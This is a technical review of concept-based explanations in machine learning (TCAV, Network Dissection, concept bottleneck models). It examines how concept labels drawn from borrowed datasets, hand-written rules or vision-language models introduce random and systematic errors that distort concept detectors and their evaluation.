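# Concept Labels from Borrowed Datasets, Rules and Other Models: How Their Errors and Drift Affect Concept-Based Explanations

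## What concept-based explanations are and where their labels come from

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms of *concepts*, which are properties that people have names for, such as "striped". An image classifier works on pixels and a fraud detector on transaction codes, but explanations in those units help few of the people who must act on the output. *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on payment fraud, contrasts the raw entry "MCC=7801" with the concept "suspicious payment".

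The parts of a neural network don't come with such names. To connect "striped" with some part of the network, a researcher needs examples marked as striped or not striped. Each mark is a *concept label*, and whatever produced the marks is the *label source*. A *gold label* comes from a person judged competent, and researchers use it as the reference in comparisons, though it can still be wrong or disputed. Gold labels are scarce, and much of the field uses *weak labels*. These are cheap and imperfect, and no person assigned them to those examples for this purpose. A weak label is *synthetic* if a program or model produced it, or if it was fixed in advance by the way an artificial example was made. Readers of the finished explanation usually see the word "striped" but not where the labels behind it came from.

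### Three uses of concept labels

One use is to find a direction inside a finished model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. She collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations, meaning the numbers the network computes, at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept activation vector* (CAV). For each zebra photograph the analyst next computes how the zebra score would change after a small step in that direction:

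$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $C$ is the concept, $k$ the class, $l$ the layer and $x$ one input. $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations at that layer, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$, $\nabla$ for the gradient, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which this number is positive:

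$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[\, S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \,\big]$$

$X_k$ is the set of all inputs of class $k$, and $|X_k|$ is the number of inputs in that set. The bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when an input meets the condition in brackets and zero otherwise. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the change, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one.

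Even a random set of images yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and reject the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected a spuriously high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put concept labels to a different use: giving names to single units of an image network. They run a large collection of images through the network, with the pixels of each image annotated by concept. For each unit they keep the regions where its activation is in the top 0.5% of all its activations. They then compare those regions with the annotated ones by intersection over union:

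$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_u(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where unit $u$ is highly active, $L_c(x)$ is the region annotated with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. A unit that scores above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector for it, and if several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest score. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, the annotated lamps also cover 1,000, and 200 pixels fall in both. The score is 200/1,800, or about 0.11, and if no other concept scores higher, the unit is labeled a "lamp" detector.

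That threshold is low, and people did not accept every name that met it. Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers about units that humans could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the workers found 71% of the automatic names descriptive, compared with 91% of the names people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that even the best example units overlap their concept by at most 30%, and that a matching name does not show what the unit contributes to the prediction.

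The third use builds the concepts into the model. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), the subject of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, first predicts concepts from the input and then computes its decision from those predictions alone. In the joint version, training looks for the two functions $f$ and $g$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

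where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training example, $y^{(i)}$ its correct decision and $c_j^{(i)}$ its label for concept $j$. The function $g$ predicts the concepts ($g_j$ is the $j$-th prediction) and $f$ turns them into a decision. $L_Y$ penalises wrong decisions, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong predictions of concept $j$, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count against the decision. There are two other versions. A sequential model learns $g$ first and then fits $f$ to its predictions; an independent model fits $f$ directly to the concept labels.

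In Koh and colleagues' example, a model grades arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and then a severity grade. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that entry and let the model recompute the grade, which is called an *intervention*. Correcting two findings cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues caution that interventions are valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones. The label $c_j^{(i)}$ in the formula stands in for the true concept, and the model has nothing more accurate to train on.

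### Where the labels come from

The cheapest way to get concept labels is to reuse them from existing datasets. Kim and colleagues took many of their concept examples from existing image collections, and for some concepts they gathered 30 pictures from a search engine. Bau and colleagues merged several annotated collections into one, Broden, and used a program to add colour names. Researchers call a concept-labelled dataset a *probe dataset* when they run it through a model to explain that model. It is usually not the data the model was trained on. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) observes that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by whether concept labels were available. Its opening example explains a "bedroom" prediction as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and sky (+1.3).

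Borrowing labels assumes that each label means the same thing, and that the concept looks the same, in the borrowed images as in those the model normally handles. It also assumes that the borrowed labels cover enough concepts. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden will score badly, no matter how clear the concept is to a person.

Hand-written rules are an older way to reduce the cost of labelling. They are a form of *weak supervision*, the practice of training on cheaper sources that are noisier or based on rules of thumb. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which experts write short programs, called labelling functions, instead of labelling examples one by one. One function looks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease in a sentence. If the chemical comes first, it marks the pair as cause and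 effect. If the disease comes first, it marks the pair as false, and if the word is absent, it assigns no label. The expert writes the rule once, and the computer can apply it to any number of sentences. Using the rule this way assumes that its trigger and the concept occur together.

*Distant supervision*, which labels examples by matching them against an outside database, shows most clearly how a labeling assumption can fail more often on different data. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) used Freebase, a public database of facts. If Freebase lists Richmond as a place in Virginia, the assumption is that any sentence naming both probably expresses that fact. "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" does, but a sentence on how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France also names a city and its country, and is much poorer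 evidence. *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) examined samples of such sentences to see how often the assumption failed. For nationality, it failed in 20% of sentences from Wikipedia, from which Freebase drew much of its content, and in 38% from the *New York Times*. The same rule failed nearly twice as often in the *Times* because news reports mention a person and a country together when something happened there, and have no need to state citizenship.

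Belém and colleagues applied distant supervision to concepts by mapping a fraud-prevention system's existing rules to concepts such as "suspicious items". The original work on CBMs also used rules to label concepts. In its knee data, radiologists had assessed most findings only in patients with definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Following an earlier study, Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else, in effect assuming that those patients had no such findings. This made the two lowest severity grades nearly impossible to tell apart using those findings, so they merged the grades, which changed the prediction task. For bird photographs, they took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows were annotated as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They note exceptions, including hidden body parts and differences of sex and age.

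Since about 2022, the most common source of concept labels for images has been another model. A *vision-language model* (VLM) is trained on images and text and can score or state whether a described concept appears in a picture. The best known is CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used no human concept labels. They had the language model GPT-3 list the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered the list, used CLIP to score every training image against every remaining phrase, and trained a concept layer to reproduce the pattern of scores. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes CLIP as the predominant backbone for CBMs, and Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free,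 Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, present their method as a departure from the norm because it does without CLIP. Language models are used to label text in the same way. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) uses one to annotate every passage with a fixed set of concepts, arguing that such labels cost a fraction of human ones.

VLM labels can be similarity scores, yes-or-no answers, or answers with a box drawn around the supposed object, as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) describe in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* Using any of them assumes that the labelling model applies the phrase as people would in the domain at hand. Debole and colleagues list known reasons for doubt, such as hallucination and reliance on shortcuts, and warn that training can pass these defects on to the CBM. Turning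 scores into labels can also assume that the images fall into two groups. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses chest x-rays that had no concept labels. A version of CLIP trained on medical images scores each x-ray against each phrase, and a clustering step splits the scores into present and absent. Such clustering returns two groups whether or not the x-rays really fall into two. A provider can also replace the labelling model and so change what gets marked, which is one form of *label drift*.

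With the last kind of source, the researcher starts from the label and makes an example to fit it. Kim and colleagues did this to check TCAV. They wrote captions into photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and replaced a known share of the captions with random words, so they knew exactly what each picture contained. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) uses colours as examples and defines "red" by a formula on their red, green and blue values. It then draws yes-or-no labels at random from the resulting probabilities, to imitate the unreliability of real labels. Such labels take little effort to make, and the researcher controls their errors. Researchers who use them assume that the artificial examples resemble the real cases the explanation is about. If a language model writes the examples, they also assume that its output matches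 the request.

### Three points at which a bad label enters

Labels are first used to fit the concept detector, which is either a CAV or the concept layer of a CBM. A classifier uses any difference between the two sets of examples, including differences nobody intended. Kim and colleagues fitted a CAV to pictures of "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs are often pictured in suits and ties. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained on the species-wide bird labels. When each concept score could use only small patches of the photograph, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts turned out to rely on the head. A plausible reason is that the head identifies the species, which determines all the labels.

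Labels also matter when someone names what was found. Network Dissection fits no detector, but its output still depends on the annotations. If annotators missed half the lamps in the probe dataset, the lamp unit's score drops and the unit may get a different name. The name also depends on the available vocabulary. For one unit, the procedure gave "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". In a CBM, the name is the column heading in the training data. Even if a score was trained on what is typical of a species, the user sees it labelled "curved beak" and will look at the beak.

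Testing is the third point, and the one where errors are hardest to notice. Kim and colleagues measure the accuracy of a CAV on held-out examples from the same concept set, and Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy on held-out labels made by the same procedure as the training labels. Such a test measures agreement with the source. Write $c$ for the true value of a concept, $w$ for the weak label and $\hat{c}$ for the model's prediction. For a concept that is either present or absent,

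$$|P(\hat{c}=c) - P(w=c)| \le P(\hat{c} \neq w)$$

because wherever prediction and weak label agree, they are right together or wrong together. The test estimates the right-hand side. It leaves $P(w=c)$, the accuracy of the source itself, entirely unknown. A detector that copies a source which is wrong a third of the time will pass with a perfect score.

On the bird data, Koh and colleagues report a concept error of about 3% against the species-wide labels. Saralajew and colleagues compared those labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found agreement on about 82% of image–concept pairs. If both figures held for the same images, the model's predictions would match the annotations of individual photographs between 79% and 85% of the time, well below their 97% match with the species-wide labels. The per-image annotations also contain errors, since only one crowdworker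 annotated each image, but keeping only the most confident annotations raised the agreement to no more than about 84%. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that a model can score 100% on the species-wide labels without detecting any individual concept, by recognising the species and assigning that species' labels.

Other checks have the same weakness. When Koh and colleagues simulated a birdwatcher correcting the model, they reused the species-wide labels as the corrections, changing them to absent where the part was out of view. They call the results optimistic for this reason. TCAV's significance test draws new random photographs each time but keeps the same concept examples, so a consistent mistake in those examples affects all 500 runs. Oikarinen and colleagues try to keep their concepts truthful by dropping any whose score in their model correlates too weakly with CLIP's score, but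 this filter cannot detect CLIP's own mistakes. Their ImageNet model at one point called a strainer a poke bonnet because the concept "a hat" was active, and a person had to look at the picture to see that there was no hat.

Combining several independent label sources works better than using one. Ratner and colleagues estimate each labelling function's accuracy without gold labels, using the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the functions, and adjust for functions whose errors are correlated. But this method can't detect a mistake that every function makes, because it produces no disagreement. Ratner and colleagues keep a hand-labelled test set for the final evaluation.

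### The case for weak labels

The people who build these systems know that their labels are imperfect, but they argue that in most fields the alternative is no concept explanation at all. Belém and colleagues had about six million payment transactions with recorded outcomes, but human concept labels for only some 1,300 of them. Companies routinely record whether a payment was fraudulent but seldom what made an analyst suspicious. The chest x-ray data had no concept labels until a model supplied them. Oikarinen and colleagues built the first CBM for ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, with 4,505 concepts. Labelling every picture for every concept by hand would take more than five billion judgements. Their whole procedure ran in at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor, and the model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for an ordinary network.

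There is also evidence that weak labels can train good models. In Ratner and colleagues' user study, experts who wrote labelling functions built models 2.8 times faster, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those trained on seven hours of hand labelling. Across several tasks, the system came within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. These comparisons are credible because the test labels did not come from the rules, but they measured only whether the model's answers were right. If a CBM's "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, the model can lose very little accuracy even though its explanation is wrong every time it mentions the beak.

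Oikarinen and colleagues say their method works best where CLIP works well. For small datasets that require specialist knowledge and already have concept labels, such as medical ones, they recommend a method that uses those labels.

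## Random and systematic label errors in theory and in controlled experiments

The harm from weak labels depends on how many examples they get wrong and which ones. A *random error* depends on nothing about the example except the true value of the concept, as when an annotator presses the wrong key one time in ten. A *systematic error* depends on other features of the example, as when a rule for "suspicious payment" marks every payment made at night. If those features are also in the model's input, the model can learn the error along with the concept, or instead of it.

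### What random flips do to a concept detector

Suppose that each label is wrong with probability $r$, whatever the example. As before, $c$ is the true value of the concept and $w$ the weak label. A label can read "present" because the concept is there and the label is right, or because the concept is absent and the label is wrong. Adding the two cases gives

$$P(w=1\mid x) = (1-r)\,P(c=1\mid x) + r\,\big(1-P(c=1\mid x)\big) = r + (1-2r)\,P(c=1\mid x)$$

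For any $r$ below one half, this is a rising straight line. With $r=0.2$, true probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.26, 0.5 and 0.74. The order of the examples and the 0.5 boundary between "probably present" and "probably absent" stay the same. With enough data, a detector trained on the flipped labels therefore ranks examples and answers yes or no as one trained on perfect labels would. Its probabilities are too close to 0.5, but anyone who knows $r$ can correct them by subtracting $r$ and dividing by $1-2r$.

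Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, start from a more general formula, in which the error rate may vary with the example and with the true value:

$$P(w=1\mid x) = \rho_0(x) + \big(1-\rho_0(x)-\rho_1(x)\big)\,P(c=1\mid x)$$

Here $\rho_0(x)$ is the chance that a label reads "present" when the concept is absent, and $\rho_1(x)$ is the chance that it misses a concept that is there. If neither rate varies across examples, the errors are still random, and the ranking survives as long as the two rates add up to less than one, but the boundary may shift. If annotators never mark an absent concept as present but miss a present one 40% of the time, the labels read "present" more often than not only where the true probability exceeds 0.83. If they miss it more than half the time, a detector that predicts the more likely label never predicts "present".

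Cannings and colleagues prove that when every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines still approach the lowest possible error rate as the training set grows. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary between classes, usually does not unless the two classes are equally common. In a simulation where one class made up 10% of cases and 30% of the labels were flipped, the lowest possible error rate was 7.0%. The first two methods came close to it with enough data, while linear discriminant analysis levelled off above it.

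A CAV is less exposed to this problem because it uses only the direction of the boundary, not its position. For a probe fitted by least squares, random label errors multiply the covariance between each activation and the label by the same factor, $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. All the weights therefore shrink by that factor, and their direction does not change.

### Two sources that are right 88% of the time

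None of this carries over to systematic errors. Suppose a concept occurs in 20% of cases, and a rule marks it whenever some trigger is present, such as a word in a text or an hour of the day. The trigger appears in 80% of the cases with the concept and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 160 | 40 |
| Concept absent | 80 | 720 |

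The rule is right in 160 + 720 cases, or 88%. An annotator who judges the concept itself but flips 12% of the labels at random would also be right 88% of the time.

We can fit a least-squares probe to each set of labels, using the concept $c$ and the trigger $t$ as inputs. The rule's labels equal $t$ exactly, so its probe has a weight of 1 on the trigger and 0 on the concept. The annotator's labels average $0.12 + 0.76c$ whether or not the trigger is present, so that probe has a weight of 0.76 on the concept and 0 on the trigger. The two probes rely on different inputs even though their label sources are equally accurate, and more data would only make each result more certain.

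The usual test is accuracy on held-out labels from the probe's own source, where the rule-trained probe scores 100% and the other probe 88%. Against the true labels, the rule-trained probe scores 88% and the other 100%, so a researcher who compares them on held-out labels will choose the wrong one. She may also misinterpret the model she is explaining. If a fraud classifier relies on the concept and ignores the trigger, a step in the direction of the rule-trained CAV leaves the classifier's score unchanged, and she will wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use the concept.

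Cannings and colleagues' formula shows why no amount of data helps. Where the trigger is present, the rule marks every example, so $\rho_0(x)=1$ and $\rho_1(x)=0$. Where it is absent, $\rho_0(x)=0$ and $\rho_1(x)=1$. In both cases $1-\rho_0(x)-\rho_1(x)$, which multiplies the true probability, is zero, so the label adds no information about the concept once the trigger's presence or absence is known.

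The example is extreme in two ways. Real label sources usually combine a trigger with some judgement about the concept. If half the labels, chosen at random, came from the rule and half from a perfect annotator, the probe would split its weight evenly between trigger and concept. The example also assumes that the trigger can be decoded from the network's activations. If the rule relied on information that left no trace there, its mistakes would act as random noise in the probe's training, and the probe could learn only the concept. So whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on what the model takes as input.

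### How correlated features and sampling affect a CAV

Even with perfect labels, a probe can learn a direction that mixes the concept with other features. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) study a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They assume that the concept has its own features in the network and that those features alone separate the two sets of examples perfectly. They prove that the classifier still gives weight to a correlated feature if that feature also separates the nearest examples. Suppose the nearest examples lie at +1 and −1 on the concept feature and at +0.5 and −0.5 on the correlated one. A boundary that uses only the concept feature is at distance 1 from them. Tilting the boundary to use both features raises the distance to about 1.12, so the classifier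 uses both, although the concept feature alone already gave perfect accuracy.

This also affects some methods for removing an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a model. These methods fit a probe for the concept and then delete the probe's direction from the model. When Kumar and colleagues applied one of them to a classifier that did not use the concept, the classifier either started using it or lost accuracy on its main task.

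Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe a further problem caused by features unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept changes only one of two activations, while unrelated variation raises or lowers both together. A classifier separates the examples better if it subtracts part of the second activation from the first, because this cancels the shared variation, but its weight vector then deviates from the concept's true direction. In one simulation, the model was insensitive to the concept by design, yet the sensitivity measured with a classifier-based CAV changed with the angle of the unrelated variation.

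Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, is the mean activation of the examples with the concept minus the mean of those without. To compare both CAVs with the true direction, Pahde and colleagues printed timestamps on some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some x-rays of hands and generated artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. They took the true direction to be the difference in activations between an image with the concept and the same image without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the pattern-based CAV was closer to this direction, but the classifier-based CAV separated the examples better. Accuracy on held-out examples, a standard check on a CAV's quality, can therefore be higher for the CAV whose direction is less accurate.

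Taking differences of means removes only variation that is unrelated to the labels. In the 88% example, the trigger is 70 percentage points more common among cases with the concept, so a pattern-based CAV fitted to perfect labels gives the trigger 0.7 times the weight of the concept, whereas least squares gave it none. With the rule's labels, the pattern-based weights are 0.61 for the concept and 1 for the trigger, which is better than ignoring the concept but still puts most of the weight on the trigger. Pahde and colleagues list correlated concepts as a topic for future research.

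The choice of random comparison images adds chance variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of a CAV falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and confirm this for image, tabular and text data and for models that combine images with text.

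Unlike the CAV, the TCAV score often doesn't settle as $N$ grows. The score depends only on the sign of the concept's effect for each input, and for some inputs the effect is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses its sign. Averaging over $s$ separate runs divides the variance by $s$. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs of modest size for TCAV scores, and one large set of random examples for work that needs the CAV's direction itself.

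Both remedies, like TCAV's significance test, leave the concept examples unchanged. If a rule chose those examples by their trigger, adding random images brings the CAV closer to a direction that contains the trigger. The results also vary less between runs, which makes them look more trustworthy.

### Flipped labels in concept bottleneck models

The large-sample theory suggests that CBMs should cope well with random label flips. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* on two image collections. CUB, the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' study, has 5,994 training images of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts. AwA2 has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, labelled with 85 concepts. Park and colleagues took the existing labels as correct, following Koh and colleagues' procedure for CUB. They then flipped each training label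 with a fixed probability and trained the models three times with different random seeds. In their main experiments, they trained the concept predictor and a linear decision layer independently.

On CUB, accuracy in naming the species fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 57.7% with 10% of the concept labels flipped, 50.3% with 20%, 23.3% with 30% and 4.0% with 40%. Accuracy on AwA2 fell less, from 86.5% with clean labels to 77.1% with 30% flipped and 41.9% with 40%. Park and colleagues also computed a concept alignment score, which measures how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts. With 40% of the labels flipped, this score fell from 84.3% to 58.4% on CUB and from 76.4% to 68.5% on AwA2.

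Concept accuracy on CUB fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%. But with 112 concepts, that means about 16 wrong entries per photograph instead of 4, and the errors were concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if it loses more accuracy than the average concept. Some concepts must meet that definition whenever losses are unequal, so the size of the gap between the two groups is more informative than the existence of a susceptible group. About 23% of concepts were susceptible. At a 40% flip rate, their accuracy was 39.6%, worse than random guessing, while the rest stayed at 98.6%. Much the same concepts were susceptible with each random seed.

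Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous. They also point to rarity, which the arithmetic supports. If a concept occurs in 5% of images and 40% of labels flip, 41% of the images are labeled "present", but only about 7% of those show the concept. A network that cannot find the few real cases does best by answering "absent" everywhere, and is then wrong on exactly the images that show the concept. That would also explain how accuracy could fall below 50%.

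The susceptible concepts matter for the decision, because in 189 of the 200 species they included all five of the concepts with the largest weights. The weights changed little with 20% of labels flipped, but at 40%, informative concepts such as "grey back" had lost most of their influence on one sparrow's score, and irrelevant concepts had gained influence.

That damage to the weights limits how much correcting the concepts by hand can help. In a model trained on clean labels, correcting every concept raised accuracy on CUB to 99.8%. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels flipped, accuracy after the same correction was 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. The decision layer had also learned from flipped labels, so its weights were wrong even when every concept was right. At 40%, the model with all 112 concepts corrected was less accurate than a model trained on clean labels with no corrections.

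People also make mistakes when they intervene. Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong corrections and found that models trained on clean labels tolerated a few of them, while models trained on flipped labels lost much more accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a model that accounts for the chance that a correction is wrong. When 20% of the corrections on CUB were wrong, it scored 93.7 on a measure of accuracy over the course of the corrections, and no other model exceeded 84.0. Accounting for wrong corrections in existing models sometimes made them worse.

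The way a CBM learns changes the picture considerably. Park and colleagues' results on CUB, in percent, were:

| Training | Accuracy on | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | species | 57.7 | 50.3 | 23.3 | 4.0 |
| | concepts | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| Sequential | species | 66.6 | 59.3 | 47.0 | 6.1 |
| | concepts | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
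| Joint | species | 75.2 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| | concepts | 85.9 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 57.3 |

Only joint training avoids the collapse in species accuracy at 40% flips, but the joint model is more worrying for explanations. It names half the birds correctly, out of 200 species, although only 57.3% of its concept predictions are right. Its concept scores must therefore contain information about the species that the concept names do not express, which is known as *leakage*. Users can easily notice the other two models' poor species accuracy, but a user of the joint model sees reasonable answers and has no obvious reason to distrust the concepts given for them.

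In Park and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels for the final decision did much less harm than wrong concept labels. They attribute this to the linear decision layer, which has too little capacity to memorise wrong labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for a task in which a model judges whether boards of handwritten digits are valid. With 30% of the training labels flipped, an ordinary network lost about twenty points of accuracy, a CBM lost about five, and a CBM with the known validity rule built in lost none.

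Other experiments with flipped concept labels found less damage. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) concerns models trained across several institutions that keep their own data and label different concepts. With 30% of the concept labels corrupted, accuracy on the final task stayed within 3.2 points of the clean result, and concept accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.4 points. Park and colleagues' figures are therefore better read as evidence of how large the loss can be than as a typical loss.

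### Why practice is harsher than the theory

The theory assumes unlimited data, but with limited data, flips increase the number of examples needed. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how much more often a concept occurs in one species than in another. Flips shrink the difference between the two species' label frequencies by a factor of $1-2r$ but do not reduce the chance variation around it. Measuring the difference equally well therefore takes at least $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. For this purpose, CUB's 5,994 training images with 40% of labels flipped provide no more information than 240 clean ones, or about 1.2 per species.

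The same calculation shows why a missing label can be better than a wrong one. Deleting 30% of labels at random leaves 70% of the information, while flipping 30% leaves at most 16%. In the experiments in *Federated Concept-Based Models*, wrong annotations also did more harm than missing ones. This favours label sources that can leave an example unlabelled, as Ratner and colleagues' labelling functions can.

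Cannings and colleagues similarly show that if each label is flipped with the same probability $r$, a classifier's shortfall from the best possible accuracy on the true labels is at most $1/(1-2r)$ times its shortfall on the flipped ones. A two-point shortfall on the flipped labels can therefore mean a shortfall of up to 2.5 points on the true labels when 10% are flipped, and up to 10 points when 40% are.

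A CBM also combines many concepts, but the theory's guarantee covers only the ranking and the yes-or-no answer for each concept separately. It does not cover the probabilities, which the decision layer usually receives. With 40% flips, even a perfect concept predictor gives 0.6 for a concept that is certainly present and 0.4 for one that is certainly absent. An independently trained decision layer, which learned from zeros and ones, then has to work with values that differ by only 0.2. This may partly explain why sequential training, in which the decision layer learns from the concept predictor's actual output, did so much better at 30% flips (47.0% against 23.3%). Both methods failed at 40%, so the explanation is at best partial.

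A linear decision layer can also magnify mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports tests with noise in up to half of the predicted concepts. A classifier that added up weighted concept scores lost more accuracy than one that compared the whole list of concepts with a typical list for each class. This is probably because a single error in a heavily weighted concept can dominate the sum. In Park and colleagues' bird models, the heavily weighted concepts were also most often wrong.

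### Training methods that tolerate flips

Park and colleagues tried to reduce the damage with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). Ordinary training looks for network weights $v$ with a low loss $\ell$. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

$$\min_{v}\; \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho}\; \ell(v+\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the change and $\rho$ the largest size allowed. The idea is that a network which has memorised individual wrong labels tends to sit at a point where small changes raise the loss sharply.

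On CUB, SAM gave modest gains in species accuracy: 3.9 points at 20% flips and 1.0 point at 40%, where accuracy was still only 5.0%. Accuracy on susceptible concepts rose by about four points at both levels, reaching 43.7% at 40% flips. SAM also added 4.7 points of species accuracy with clean labels, so on this dataset it seems to improve training in general more than it corrects for wrong labels. In other settings, it helped more with noisy labels than with clean ones. On AwA2, the gain rose from 1.3 points with clean labels to 4.7 at 40% flips. With a different type of network, a vision transformer, SAM raised accuracy on CUB from 31.1% to 47.3% at 20% flips.

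Choosing which concepts to correct made a larger difference. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting ten random concepts raised CUB accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten the model was least certain about raised it to 82.0%. Adding SAM brought this to 85.1%. With 40% flipped, correcting ten concepts chosen by uncertainty and using SAM left accuracy at only 12.4%. All of these corrections used the clean labels, whereas a real user would have to rely on her own judgement.

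Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the loss function instead. They point out that even a correct dataset produces wrong labels during training, because the usual random cropping can cut a bird's tail out of the picture while the label for the tail stays. Their method, *concept preference optimisation* (CPO), adapts a technique for training language models on human preferences. It doesn't assume that a label is correct, only that it is better than the model's own guess:

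$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid x)}{\pi_0(w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(w'\mid x)}{\pi_0(w'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the label in the dataset and $w'$ is a guess drawn at random from the model's current prediction. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a label, and $\pi_0$ is a starting assumption, here that all labels are equally likely. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and guesses.

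For a yes-or-no concept, the two terms cancel when the guess matches the label, so the model learns nothing from that example. When the guess and the label differ, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the dataset's label. Cross-entropy pushes the model towards that label with a strength of $1-p$. CPO pushes only when the guess differs from the label, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its average strength is $(1-p)^2$.

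Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the training signal less under CPO than under cross-entropy. But the proof measures the absolute size of the distortion, and CPO shrinks the whole signal. When the model assigns a label 90% probability, that label's contribution to the signal drops from 0.1 to 0.01. When the model assigns it only 10%, the label is more likely to be wrong, but its contribution drops only from 0.9 to 0.81. Labels with low predicted probability therefore make up a larger share of the signal under CPO, so the proof alone does not explain why the method would resist errors.

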